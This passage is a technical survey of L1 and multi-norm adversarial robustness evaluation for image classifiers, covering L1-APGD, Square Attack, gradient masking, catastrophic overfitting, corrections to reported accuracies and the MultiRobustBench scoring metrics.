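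For a budget of ε, the version of L1-APGD in AutoAttack spends the first 30% of its iterations in a ball of radius 3ε, the next 30% in a ball of radius 2ε, and the last 40% in the ball of radius ε. With a budget of 12 and 100 iterations, it runs 30 iterations at radius 36, 30 at 24 and 40 at 12. Each time the radius shrinks, the attack projects its current result onto the smaller ball and continues from there.

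The points with the highest loss probably lie on the edges and corners of S, and a search restricted to S might need many iterations to reach them. These points are in the interior of a larger ball, where they are easier to approach. Only the last 40 iterations produce valid adversarial examples, but on the two CIFAR-10 models for which Croce and Hein plotted progress, those iterations were enough for the attack to outperform both the older attacks and the version of L1-APGD that stays within the budget throughout.

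On these two models, even the version without the larger balls lowered accuracy further in 25 iterations than SLIDE or Maini and colleagues' attack did in 100.

#### The same attack in training

The difference between fixed and adaptive steps also matters in adversarial training. When Croce and Hein trained a CIFAR-10 network against ten-step SLIDE, it was robust at first. After about 4,000 training iterations, its accuracy under L1-APGD fell to nearly zero, though it still resisted SLIDE. The network had learned to withstand SLIDE's particular perturbations, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

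Moving 5% of the values per step instead of 1% prevented the collapse, but left the network with about 50% robust accuracy, roughly ten points less than training with ten steps of L1-APGD. Tramèr and Boneh had also seen overfitting with a fixed number of values, and suggested choosing the number at random and taking 20 steps. Croce and Hein suspect that SLIDE's examples all have about the same sparsity, so the network never trains on the rest of the threat model, but their experiments don't distinguish this from the simpler explanation that SLIDE is a weaker attack.

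### Square Attack in L1

The original Square Attack supported only the L∞ and L2 norms. Its L2 version builds a perturbation on the surface of the ball and then clips the pixel values. This works poorly in L1 because clipping leaves part of the allowed perturbation unused.

Croce and Hein kept the random search but changed how it builds each candidate. The attack picks two random square windows in the current perturbation. It sets the perturbation in one window to zero and moves the freed budget, along with any unused budget, to the other. It then multiplies the whole perturbation by three, applies the exact projection, and keeps the result if the true label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong label shrinks.

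Multiplying the change by three and projecting back makes it sparser. Suppose three values change by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the budget is 1, and each value can change by up to 1. Tripling gives 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3. The projection subtracts 0.85 from each and sets the negative result to 0, which leaves 0.95, 0.05 and 0. The total is still 1, but almost all of it is now on one value. Without the tripling, the projection would leave the changes as they were, because they already fit the budget.

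L1 Square Attack lowered accuracy further than two older black-box attacks on all 12 CIFAR-10 models. One was the Pointwise Attack, which earlier multi-norm papers had used to test L1 robustness although it was designed for L0. The other, ZO-ADMM, searches for the smallest change that fools the model. On an L∞-trained ResNet-50, accuracy was 28.0% under L1 Square Attack, 57.6% under the Pointwise Attack and 69.3% under ZO-ADMM. ZO-ADMM usually found such a change, but couldn't shrink it to an L1 norm of 12 within the 5,000 queries that Croce and Hein allowed. An evaluation that relied on either older attack would have been much less likely to detect gradient masking in L1.

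### Comparing the attacks at 100 iterations

Croce and Hein compared L1-APGD, using the first of its two losses, cross-entropy, with five other gradient-based attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with a budget of 12. Besides SLIDE and FAB, they tested EAD, ALMA and B&B. EAD (the elastic-net attack) and ALMA (an augmented Lagrangian method) look for small changes that make the model misclassify the image. B&B starts from an image the model already assigns to another class and works back towards the original.

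Each attack ran for 100 iterations, except that EAD ran nine times as many and B&B used ten extra forward passes. Square Attack had 5,000 queries. These are the accuracies on eight of the 12 models, in percent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

| Model and training | EAD | ALMA | SLIDE | B&B | FAB | L1-APGD | L1 Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, L1-APGD training | 64.6 | 65.0 | 66.6 | 62.4 | 67.5 | 61.3 | 71.8 |
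| Madaan and colleagues, three norms | 55.3 | 58.1 | 56.1 | 55.2 | 56.8 | 54.7 | 62.8 |
| Maini and colleagues, AVG | 51.8 | 54.2 | 53.8 | 52.1 | 61.8 | 50.4 | 68.4 |
| Maini and colleagues, MSD | 51.6 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 50.7 | 54.6 | 49.7 | 63.5 |
| Rice and colleagues, L2 | 37.7 | 45.2 | 32.3 | 35.2 | 37.0 | 27.1 | 50.3 |
| Carmon and colleagues, L∞ | 25.1 | 18.4 | 19.7 | 18.7 | 31.1 | 13.1 | 34.5 |
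| Engstrom and colleagues, L∞ | 14.5 | 19.4 | 14.2 | 12.2 | 20.9 | 8.0 | 28.0 |
| Xiao and colleagues, L∞ | 44.9 | 74.5 | 33.3 | 72.6 | 78.9 | 41.4 | 20.2 |

L1-APGD was the strongest attack on 11 of the 12 models. On those 11, it lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 11.7 points more than SLIDE and by 0.5 to 5.3 points more than the second-best attack. The second-best attack was SLIDE on some models, EAD on one, ALMA on another and B&B on most of the rest.

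L1-APGD's advantage was smallest on the three networks trained against all three norms, which are the models that matter most for union accuracy. There it was only 0.5 to 1.4 points ahead of the next-best attack, or 5 to 14 images out of 1,000. A careful evaluator using B&B or EAD could have come close to the same L1 figures, but it would have taken longer. On one small network, testing 1,000 images took 27 seconds with L1-APGD, 105 with EAD and 149 with B&B.

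The exception is Xiao and colleagues' network. Its output changes in jumps, which makes the gradient misleading, so choosing steps carefully doesn't help much. The network's accuracy was 41.4% under L1-APGD, 33.3% under SLIDE and 20.2% under Square Attack. SLIDE reduced it further, to 28.2%, when it changed only three values per step.

With more computation, L1-APGD also falls behind B&B on the L1-trained ResNet-18, which seems slightly overfitted to L1-APGD. Ten restarts of B&B reduced accuracy to 59.9%, while five restarts of L1-APGD on each of its two losses reduced it to 60.3%.

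Croce and Hein also tested two CIFAR-100 models and two ImageNet models, using a budget of 60 for ImageNet, and L1-APGD was again the strongest attack on all four. The difference in speed was larger on ImageNet, where 100 iterations on 1,000 images took 254 seconds with L1-APGD and 3,612 seconds with B&B.

### Newer L1 attacks

Recent work improves on L1-APGD mainly by changing how it is run. The largest L1 ensemble built by Scionis and colleagues uses 9,000 of its 12,000 passes per image on the minimum-norm version of L1-APGD. This version keeps the sparse steps and the exact projection, but lowers the perturbation budget after a success and raises it after a failure. Most of the remaining passes go to PDPGD.

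The ensemble's small advantage over AutoAttack in L1 came with more computation. On the 13 test models, AutoAttack's L1 mode used at most 3,682 passes per image on average. The ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on two models with a limit of 4,000 passes, and on ten with a limit of 12,000. The largest improvement was 2.5 points, on an ImageNet model. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra passes rather than a better method.

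Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, found a simpler sign that L1-APGD still misses adversarial examples. They kept the L1 budget but capped how far any single value could move, and built the cap into the exact projection. L1-APGD sometimes succeeded more often with the cap than without it. A perfect attack never would, because any change that obeys the cap is also valid without it.

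They ran the attack on 700 ImageNet images that an undefended ResNet-50 classified correctly, with an L1 budget of 20. A single run succeeded on 88.71% of the images with no cap on how much each value could change, and on 92.71% with a cap of 64/255. The uncapped run had therefore missed valid adversarial examples on at least 28 images. With five runs of each version, the gap narrowed from four percentage points to two.

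The gap was much larger on an undefended vision transformer. L1-APGD succeeded on 63.50% of 800 images without a cap, and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Without a cap, it was also weaker than SLIDE (71.12%) and FMN (76.00%). These were single runs of 100 steps, not full AutoAttack, but they suggest that one run of L1-APGD may be unreliable on a type of model that its designers didn't test.

Shirian and colleagues also show that an attack can succeed far more often when it enforces a cap during the search than when the result is clipped afterwards. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network with a cap of 16/255, L1-APGD succeeded on about 92% of images when it applied the cap at every step, but on 47% when they ran it without the cap and clipped the finished change. FMN's success rate fell from about 92% to 4%. This is a more extreme form of the mistake in the two-stage projection, because clipping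 discards part of the change and the attack can't use that budget elsewhere.

The results on adversarially trained models were different. Against Maini and colleagues' MSD network, with an L1 budget of 4, L1-APGD succeeded on 12.14% of the images without a cap and 11.96% with a cap of 64/255. Two L∞-trained transformers were more sensitive to the cap, and even the loosest one eliminated more than 5% of L1-APGD's successes. On the ImageNet transformer, without a cap, SLIDE succeeded on only 6.02% of images, compared with 20.79% for L1-APGD. By default, SLIDE changes 1% of the input values per step, or about 1,500 on ImageNet, which is probably far too many for a budget of 20. Croce and Hein had reduced the default to 0.1% for that dataset.

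A capped run could still help in a union evaluation, even if it succeeds on no more images than an uncapped one, because the two may succeed on different images. It takes about as much compute as another restart. Shirian and colleagues did not measure the combined success of the two on robust models, so it is unknown whether adding a capped run would find adversarial examples for more images than adding an ordinary restart.

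## How weak L1 attacks inflated early results

Measured L1 accuracy can be too high because of gradient masking, where the model's gradients point in useless directions, so even a well-built attack that follows them fails. It can also be too high because of a poor search, where the gradients are informative but the attack uses them badly. Early multi-norm papers had both problems. An attack that ignores gradients will often expose masking, but only a better attack, usually a gradient-based one, can correct a poor search.

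### Models that masked their gradients

Maini and colleagues tested L1 robustness with their own L1 version of PGD and two attacks that use only the model's decisions, salt-and-pepper noise and the Pointwise Attack. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white until the label changes. The Pointwise Attack starts from such an image and restores the original values one at a time, as long as the label stays wrong. Both were designed for L0, but changing k values gives an L1 norm of at most k, so their results also apply to L1.

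These are some of their results, in percent, with budgets of 12 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on MNIST:

| Dataset | Trained against | L1 PGD | Pointwise Attack | All L1 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L1 only | 69.1 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | all three norms, MAX | 39.5 | 63.3 | 39.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | all three norms, AVG | 54.0 | 77.0 | 54.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | all three norms, MSD | 53.4 | 69.7 | 53.0 |
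| MNIST | L∞ only | 61.8 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| MNIST | L1 only | 74.6 | 89.1 | 70.0 |
| MNIST | all three norms, MAX | 61.2 | 65.3 | 52.6 |
| MNIST | all three norms, AVG | 66.5 | 45.4 | 39.2 |
| MNIST | all three norms, MSD | 70.4 | 70.7 | 65.0 |

The clearest case of masking is the CIFAR-10 model in the first row. L1 PGD, the attack it was trained on, lowered its accuracy by only four points from 73.3% on clean images, compared with 31 points for the AVG model. But the Pointwise Attack, which uses much less information about its target, made the first-row model misclassify almost every image.

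The model's results in the other norms were also odd. A single-step L∞ attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), reduced its accuracy to 12.7%, while Maini and colleagues' own 100-step L∞ PGD reduced it only to 29.8%. Random Gaussian noise within the L2 budget lowered its accuracy by 11 points, but lowered that of each of the other five CIFAR-10 models by about one point at most. The model's union accuracy was 0.0% under the full suite, but could have been as high as 28.9% if they had run only their three PGD attacks.

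On MNIST, the AVG model's L1 accuracy fell from 66.5% under PGD to 45.4% under the Pointwise Attack. The inflation is less obvious for the MAX model, because the Pointwise Attack alone was slightly weaker than PGD. But the two attacks succeeded on different images, and together they reduced its L1 accuracy to 52.6%.

Masking also made the training methods look more effective than they were. Maini and colleagues trained many MNIST models with different settings and tested them with PGD in all three norms. Nearly all of these models had more than 50% union accuracy. Once the tests included the Pointwise Attack, only 10% of the MAX models kept a union accuracy above 40%, and AVG was even more sensitive to its settings. About 40% of the MSD models still had a union accuracy above 50%.

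The older methods gave reasonable MNIST results only when MAX training was stopped after four epochs and AVG's L1 training budget was raised from 10 to 12. Models that were vulnerable to gradient-free attacks often had first-layer thresholding filters, which Tramèr and Boneh had blamed for gradient masking, but the number of these filters did not reliably predict a model's robustness.

### Catastrophic overfitting

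Masking can appear suddenly during training, as in the collapse under SLIDE described in the previous section. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports an L∞ example in which this happened around epoch 13 of training with FGSM. Accuracy under FGSM jumped on both the training and the test images, while test accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed. Testing on new images therefore doesn't reveal the problem if the evaluator uses the same attack as in training.

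The L∞ examples in that paper involve single-step attacks, but in L1, more steps do not seem to be enough to prevent the problem. Croce and Hein used ten steps of SLIDE, and Maini and colleagues trained their L1-only model on 50-step attacks. Croce and Hein also cite a 2020 paper on gated batch normalization in which an L1-trained model's accuracy under another attack, B&B, was less than half its accuracy under L1 PGD.

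As the previous section mentioned, Croce and Hein suspect that the sparsity of the training examples is to blame. The examples may be too similar in sparsity, or they may simply be too sparse. Four ways of training a CIFAR-10 network against L1 changes help to separate them:

| Training attack | Values moved per step | Steps | L1 accuracy under stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues' L1 PGD | 5 to 20, chosen at random | 50 | 7.9% |
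| SLIDE, default setting | 31 | 10 | near 0% |
| SLIDE, 5% setting | 154 | 10 | about 50% |
| L1-APGD | 154 at first, then adaptive | 10 | about 60% |

Moving a fixed number of values per step can't be the whole cause of the collapse, because SLIDE at the 5% setting does this and did not cause one. Maini and colleagues varied the number, partly to reduce masking, and their model still failed. The two attacks that worked both began with much denser steps, which fits the idea that the other attacks' examples were too sparse. The comparison is rough because the networks and training schedules were not all the same, and the number of values moved per step is not the number changed in the finished example.

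Later work supports the same explanation. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) attribute catastrophic overfitting in L1 training to overfitting to sparse perturbations. They say this results from coordinate descent, the usual method, which changes only the few input values with the largest gradients. Their alternative, Fast-EG-L1, takes a single step based on Euclidean geometry instead of using coordinate descent, and they report that it trains without catastrophic overfitting.

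If a single step without coordinate descent avoids the collapse and ten sparse steps do not, SLIDE's failure in training can't be due only to its weakness as an attack, because one step is normally weaker than ten. It remains unclear whether varying the sparsity helps once the steps are dense enough.

Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) found in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* that single-step L0 training also suffers from catastrophic overfitting, which they attribute to the attack changing the wrong pixels. They found that the loss is more uneven in L0 training than in L1, L2 or L∞ training, so this explanation may not fully apply to L1.

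Training against several norms seems to make L1 training more stable. Maini and colleagues' L1-only model had 7.9% L1 accuracy, but their MSD and AVG models had more than 50% under the same attacks. Croce and Hein later retrained MAX, AVG and MSD from scratch, using ten steps of SLIDE at its default setting for the L1 part. L1-only training had collapsed under almost the same conditions, but these ResNet-18 models had between 48.6% and 52.1% L1 accuracy under L1-APGD. This is probably because L∞ and L2 attacks change most of the image, so the model also trains on dense perturbations.

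For the ResNet-18, they reported the most robust checkpoint from each run, which could hide a collapse later in training. For the larger WideResNet-28-10, they used the final checkpoint, where MAX still had 47.4% union accuracy and therefore at least 47.4% L1 accuracy.

### Attacks that searched badly

The CIFAR-10 models that Maini and colleagues trained with AVG and MSD don't show the same signs of masking. Gradient-free attacks were much weaker against them than gradient-based ones. Their reported L1 accuracies were still too high, because they depended almost entirely on L1 PGD. Adding the suite's other two L1 attacks lowered MSD's accuracy by only 0.4 points and did not lower AVG's at all.

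In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein compared the L1 accuracies reported for five models with their own measurements at a budget of 12. The "older attacks" column counts an image as correct only if it survives EAD, ALMA, SLIDE, B&B and the Pointwise Attack, with most of them given restarts or extra iterations. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Trained against | Reported | One run of SLIDE | Older attacks combined | AutoAttack | Drop from reported to AutoAttack |
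|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | L∞, L2, L1 | 54.0 | 53.8 | 47.3 | 46.8 | 7.2 |
| MSD | L∞, L2, L1 | 53.0 | 53.2 | 46.8 | 46.5 | 6.5 |
| Madaan and colleagues | L∞, L2, L1 | 55.0 | 56.1 | 51.8 | 51.9 | 3.1 |
| Xu and Yang | L∞ | 59.63 | 18.2 | 6.9 | 7.6 | 52.0 |
| Kim and colleagues | L∞ | 81.18 | 25.1 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 66.1 |

The models by Xu and Yang and by Kim and colleagues used self-supervised contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognize altered copies of the same picture. Kim and colleagues could not share their original models for privacy reasons, so Croce and Hein trained a new one with the published code. The new model matched the original's robust accuracy under the original evaluation code, but not its clean accuracy. The last row therefore compares two different models trained with the same method.

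An existing attack was enough to reveal the two largest errors. A single run of SLIDE, published in 2019, lowered accuracy to 18.2% on Xu and Yang's model and to 25.1% on the retrained one. Even ZO-ADMM, the weakest black-box attack in the comparison, lowered the retrained model's accuracy to 67.8%, well below the reported 81.18%.

These figures had made two models trained only against L∞ attacks look more robust to L1 changes than three multi-norm models, which had trained on L1 attacks. AutoAttack reversed that order. The multi-norm models' reported accuracies had differed by at most two points, but under AutoAttack, Madaan and colleagues' model was about five points more accurate than the other two.

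The smaller errors for AVG and MSD came from several weaknesses in the search. For AVG, one run of SLIDE gave an accuracy of 53.8%, close to what Maini and colleagues had reported. Replacing SLIDE with one run of L1-APGD on the cross-entropy loss lowered the accuracy to 50.4%. Five runs lowered it to 48.9%, and adding five runs on the targeted DLR loss lowered it to 46.8%. The better attack accounts for about half of the seven-point drop, and the extra runs and second loss account for the rest.

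Using more of the older attacks would also have removed most of the error in the original evaluations. All five together came within 0.5 points of AutoAttack on AVG and 0.3 on MSD. But they needed more than twice the computation, and one of them, ALMA, appeared only after Maini and colleagues' paper. B&B was already available, and ten restarts of it alone lowered accuracy to 49.0% on AVG and 47.7% on MSD.

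### What the corrections do to union accuracy

The new L1 results limit how much of Maini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 union accuracies for MSD (47.0%) and AVG (40.6%) can be right.

Let U be the reported union accuracy, and suppose that new attacks lower L1 accuracy from a to a′. If both tests use the same model and images, and the new attacks succeed wherever the old ones did, the corrected union accuracy U′ must satisfy

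U − (a − a′) ≤ U′ ≤ min(U, a′)

The lower limit applies if every image that newly failed under L1 attack had previously survived all the attacks, and the upper limit applies if as many of these images as possible had already failed in another norm.

For MSD, L1 accuracy fell from 53.0% to 46.5%, so union accuracy must be between 40.5% and 46.5%, and the reported 47.0% is at least half a percentage point too high. For AVG, L1 accuracy fell from 54.0% to 46.8%, but union accuracy could still be the reported 40.6%. AVG had only 42.5% accuracy under L∞ attacks, and it had classified 13.4% of the images correctly under L1 attacks but not under attacks in another norm. The 7.2% newly lost in L1 could all be among those images. If none are, AVG's union accuracy falls to 33.4%.

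The L1 error is thus less likely to have affected AVG's union accuracy, even though AVG's error was larger than MSD's. MSD balanced the norms better, with reported accuracies of 48.0% in L∞ and 53.0% in L1, so its union accuracy depended more on an accurate test in each norm.

These limits assume that both groups tested the same models on the same images, which may not be true for MSD. Its clean accuracy was 81.1% in the original paper and 82.1% in *Mind the Box*, while AVG's was 84.6% in both. If both groups used the same 1,000 images, the MSD models may have been different checkpoints. The limits also don't account for errors in the L∞ and L2 tests. Croce and Hein's later figure of 41.4% for the MSD model is near the bottom of the range, but it also reflects stronger attacks in the other norms and the slightly larger L∞ budget.

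Replacing the reported L1 figures with the new measurements lowers the upper limit on union accuracy much more for the two contrastive models. The limit falls from 59.6% to 7.6% for Xu and Yang's model and from 81.2% to 15.1% for Kim and colleagues'. Their actual union accuracy could be lower still, depending on their L∞ and L2 accuracies.

### Checks for an inflated L1 accuracy

Several simple checks can reveal a problem with an accuracy figure before publication. They do not all detect the same problem, and none can prove that the figure is correct.

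#### A black-box attack beats a white-box attack

A white-box attack has all the information that a black-box attack has, plus the gradients. If it does worse, the gradients are probably misleading, especially if the difference is large. The Pointwise Attack's result on the L1-only CIFAR-10 model is an example. Another warning sign is a single-step attack beating a many-step attack in the same norm, as FGSM did on that model, though a badly chosen step size can also cause this.

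The black-box attack has to be reasonably strong for this check to work. On the Xiao network from the previous sections, the Pointwise Attack lowered accuracy five points further than L1-APGD, which already suggests masking. Square Attack lowered it 21 points further and made the masking obvious. Even if the black-box attack does worse, as on AVG and MSD, the gradient-based search may still be poor.

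#### Accuracy stays high at a huge budget

A working attack should always succeed if its budget is large enough. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1, so no value is more than 0.5 from the middle of its range. An L1 budget of 1,536 is therefore enough to turn every image the same plain grey. The classifier must then give every image the same label, so its accuracy can be at most 10% on a test set with equal numbers of all ten classes. With a budget of 3,072, the attacker can replace the image with any other, and accuracy should be zero. An attack that leaves accuracy well above these limits is failing.

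If accuracy barely falls after a small increase in budget, the model may be robust or the attack may be weak. On Xiao's network, Croce and Hein ran ALMA for 1,000 iterations and measured 75.3% accuracy at a budget of 8 and 75.0% at 12. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 22.4% and 16.9% at the same budgets, so ALMA's result hardly changed because the attack was barely working at either one. For comparison, one run of L1-APGD reduced the MSD model's accuracy to 49.7% at a budget of 12 and 40.9% at 16.

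#### More steps or restarts lower accuracy

If accuracy keeps falling as an attack gets more computation, the attack has not yet found all the adversarial examples it can. On the AVG model, raising ALMA's iterations from 100 to 1,000 lowered accuracy from 54.2% to 49.7%, and giving B&B ten restarts lowered it from 52.1% to 49.0%. The smaller budgets therefore overestimated robustness by at least three points.

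Giving an attack more computation can show that its search was incomplete, but an attack that doesn't improve may just be stuck. ALMA gained nothing from ten times as many iterations on Xiao's network, even though it overestimated the network's accuracy under attack by more than 50 points. SLIDE's progress also levels off early on ordinary models. Ten restarts lowered AVG's accuracy by only 1.5 points, to 52.3%, still well above the 46.8% measured with AutoAttack.

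#### Attacks succeed on different images

Two nearly perfect attacks would succeed on almost the same images, so running both would lower accuracy very little more than running one. A large additional drop means that each attack misses many adversarial examples that the other finds. On Maini and colleagues' MNIST model trained with MAX, all the L1 attacks together left 52.6% accuracy, 8.6 points less than the strongest one alone. On the CIFAR-10 MSD model, L1-APGD left 48.6% with one loss and 47.4% with the other. Full AutoAttack left 46.5%, 0.9 points below the stronger of the two.

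Attacks that share a weakness can agree and still be wrong. On Xiao's network, ALMA, B&B and FAB, which all use gradients, each left accuracy above 70% at 100 iterations, when the true figure was at most 16.9%. It's therefore better to compare attacks that work in different ways, including at least one that uses no gradients. No older attack was reliable on its own. Even with more computation, EAD, ALMA, SLIDE and B&B each left at least one of the 12 CIFAR-10 models with accuracy more than ten points higher than AutoAttack did.

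#### Training and testing with the same attack

Even with stronger attacks, a model can overfit to the test. Croce and Hein's network trained on L1-APGD did slightly better under AutoAttack (60.3%) than under the five older attacks combined (59.7%). At a budget of 8, both figures were 70.6%, so the difference appeared only at the budget used in training. The effect is very mild compared with the collapse under SLIDE, but it means AutoAttack can slightly favour models trained on L1-APGD.

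The same issue affects Croce and Hein's later comparison of multi-norm methods. They trained SAT and E-AT with L1-APGD but used SLIDE for MAX, AVG and MSD, and then tested all five with L1-APGD. This may have given SAT and E-AT a small advantage in L1. If it was as small as the 0.6 points above, it explains little of E-AT's 4.4-point L1 lead over MAX. It would have affected the union results even less, because L∞ was the hardest norm for all five methods.

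## Benchmarks that go beyond norms

An attacker can also change a picture in ways that norms describe poorly. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left is barely visible, but it changes most of the pixel values and can exceed all three of the usual budgets. Several benchmarks cover such changes, but they combine the results in different ways, and most do not report union accuracy.

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack. Each type has 20 evenly spaced strengths, which makes 180 attacks per model:

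| Attack type | What the attacker changes | Step | Greatest strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | pixel values | 1.5 | 30 |
| L2 | pixel values | 0.125 | 2.5 |
| L∞ | pixel values | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| ReColor | colours, with similar shifts for neighbouring pixels | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| StAdv | the position of each pixel, by a small amount | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| Elastic | the shape of the image, through a smooth warp | 0.05 | about 1 |
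| L1 JPEG | the numbers that encode the compressed image | 1 | 20 |
| L∞ JPEG | the same numbers | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| LPIPS | anything, within a limit on perceptual distance | 0.025 | 0.5 |

LPIPS measures how far apart two pictures are by comparing the features a trained network computes from them. It matches human judgements of similarity better than the norms do. For perturbations limited by LPIPS distance, Dai and colleagues ran two attacks and counted an image as robust only if the classifier labelled it correctly under both.

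A binary search over the 20 strengths finds the smallest one that fools the model, and takes at most five runs per image for each attack type.

### The competitiveness ratio

An accuracy of 30% may be good under a severe attack and poor under a mild one. The benchmark therefore divides a model's accuracy under each attack by the accuracy of a reference model trained against that attack. For a model h and an attack P at a given strength, the competitiveness ratio (CR) is

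CR = 100 × acc(h, P) / acc*(P)

In theory, acc*(P) is the best accuracy that any model of the allowed kind could reach. Nobody knows that number, so Dai and colleagues estimated it by training ResNet-18 networks directly on the attack and averaging the accuracy of three runs. Some of the tested models are larger than a ResNet-18, so a ratio can exceed 100.

The average score is the unweighted mean of these ratios over all 180 attacks and the case of no attack. The worst-case score is the lowest of the 181 ratios.

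Suppose a model has 40% accuracy under one attack and 5% under another, and the reference accuracy is 50% for both. The model reaches 80% and 10% of the reference accuracy, so its average score is 45 and its worst-case score is 10.

Dai and colleagues also define two variants that combine the accuracies before dividing. One divides the model's mean accuracy by the mean reference accuracy, and the other divides its lowest accuracy by the lowest reference accuracy, even if those two values come from different attacks. Suppose a model has 10% accuracy against one attack, where the reference has 50%, and 15% against another, where the reference has 20%. The ratios are 20 and 75, so the worst-case score is 20, but the second variant gives 10/20, or 50. The second variant is never lower than the worst-case score.

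On the benchmark's models, both variant formulas gave higher scores than the formulas used for ranking. The first variant left the top three models unchanged. The second reversed the order of the top three in the worst-case ranking.

### Why the worst-case score is not a union accuracy

The worst-case score takes the minimum over attacks after accuracy has been averaged over the test images, whereas union accuracy takes the worst result for each image before averaging. Suppose one attack fools a model on half of the images and another fools it on the other half. The model's accuracy is 50% under each attack, so with reference accuracies of 50% its worst-case score would be 100, even though its union accuracy is zero.

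Dai and colleagues object that a single very hard attack can dominate union accuracy. If even the best possible model does no better than chance under one attack, every model's union accuracy is low and the other attacks barely affect it. Dividing by a reference accuracy fixes this, but the result is no longer the share of images that withstand an attacker who can choose freely among the attacks. Their binary search finds the smallest successful strength for every image and attack type, which is enough to compute both measures.

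### The best scores

No model is in the top three on both leaderboards. Two of the top three models by average score were trained with Madaan and colleagues' three-norm method. The other is a network that Rebuffi and colleagues trained against L2 changes with a million extra synthetic images.

Two of the three leading defences in the worst-case ranking were trained on LPIPS attacks. One uses perceptual adversarial training (PAT), a method by Laidlaw and colleagues, and the other, an earlier defence by Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, adds a penalty to PAT. The third, by Jin and Rinard, was trained with random perturbations instead of adversarial examples.

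| Ranking | Model | Clean accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Madaan and colleagues, extra data | 88.87% | 67.76 |
| Average | Rebuffi and colleagues, L2 | 91.79% | 65.44 |
| Average | Madaan and colleagues | 81.45% | 63.54 |
| Worst case | Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, LPIPS | 72.47% | 3.30 |
| Worst case | Laidlaw and colleagues, LPIPS | 71.58% | 3.04 |
| Worst case | Jin and Rinard | 72.14% | 2.47 |

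The three models with the best worst-case scores rank fourth to sixth by average score and have the lowest clean accuracies of all 16 models. Dai and colleagues suggest that there may be a trade-off between clean accuracy and worst-case robustness. The scores at the top of the worst-case ranking differ by less than one point, on a scale where 100 means matching the reference, so they are weak evidence for such a trade-off.

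Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest. The best average ratio over the 20 elastic strengths was 38.48, and the best over the 20 StAdv strengths was 50.35. Models outside the top three by average score achieved both.

### Worse than random guessing

Dai and colleagues conclude that every model does worse than random guessing against the worst attack. For comparison, a classifier that always answers "frog" is right on 10% of the CIFAR-10 test images, because the dataset has ten classes of equal size, and no attack can change its answer. A reference accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so this classifier's ratio is at least 10 for every attack. Its worst-case score would be more than three times the best on the leaderboard.

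The frog classifier's lowest ratio would probably come from the no-attack case, where the reference accuracy is highest. If that accuracy is 95%, the classifier scores 10.5. Untrained networks also start near 10% accuracy, and Dai and colleagues found that the worst-case score of L∞-trained models falls quickly during the first 50 epochs.

The conclusion does not depend on using ResNet-18 networks as references. A score of 3.30 means that, under at least one attack, the model's accuracy is 3.30% of the reference accuracy, and so at most 3.30%, which is below 10% whatever the reference is. Better references would lower the scores further. They could also change the ranking, because each model's score comes from the attack that gives it the lowest ratio.

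The range of strengths matters far more. The L∞ attacks go up to 0.1 (25.5/255), over three times the usual budget, the L2 attacks up to five times, and the L1 attacks up to two and a half times. Of the 20 strengths in each norm, only six in L∞, four in L2 and eight in L1 are within the usual budgets. Models trained at those budgets therefore face mostly stronger attacks, and a single failure at the top of the range sets the worst-case score. The finding is that no model resists all 180 attacks. It doesn't mean that accuracy is below 10% at the usual budgets, so it is consistent with the union accuracies above 40% that some models in the previous sections reach at those budgets.

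Elastic attacks also seem to have a large influence on the worst-case score. When Dai and colleagues trained networks on LPIPS attacks for up to 200 epochs, this score fell as training went on. When they calculated it separately for each attack type, it generally rose for every type except elastic. Adding elastic attacks to the training hardly changed these trends.

Without the elastic attacks, the LPIPS-trained models would probably score higher, but it is less certain that they would pass 10. A model trained at 8/255 could easily have near-zero accuracy under L∞ changes three times as large, so another attack type might become the worst.

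### The stability constant

The leaderboards also give a stability constant (SC), which shows how sharply a model's accuracy changes between attacks of similar difficulty. The difficulty s(P) of an attack is the error rate of the reference networks trained on it. The constant is the largest value of

|acc(h, P₁) − acc(h, P₂)| / |s(P₁) − s(P₂)|

where P₁ is an attack covered by the model's training, P₂ is any other attack in the benchmark, and their difficulties differ by at most three percentage points. A low value is better. For example, let the reference error be 40% for an L2 attack used in training and 42% for an elastic attack. If the model has 60% accuracy under the first and 20% under the second, this pair gives 40/2, or 20.

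The published constants are much larger than that, from 458 to 5,823 for the models trained on adversarial examples. Two accuracies can differ by at most 100 points, so if both parts of the fraction are in the same units, a constant of 5,823 requires two attacks whose reference errors differ by less than 0.02 points. Averages over three training runs are unlikely to be that precise, so chance may decide which pair of attacks sets the constant. Reducing the three-point limit to one point, or raising it, generally left the constants unchanged, as one would expect if the pairs that set them were almost tied.

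The constant also depends on the attacks used in training, so MultiRobustBench's website recommends it only for comparing models with the same training threat model. Jin and Rinard's model has a constant of 1.75, but its training threat model includes only the case of no attack, which leaves few pairs to compare.

### Model size, training length and extra data

The 16 models differ in size, training data and training time, so the leaderboards can't separate the effects of these factors. To separate them, Dai and colleagues trained more networks using LPIPS, L∞, L2 or all three.

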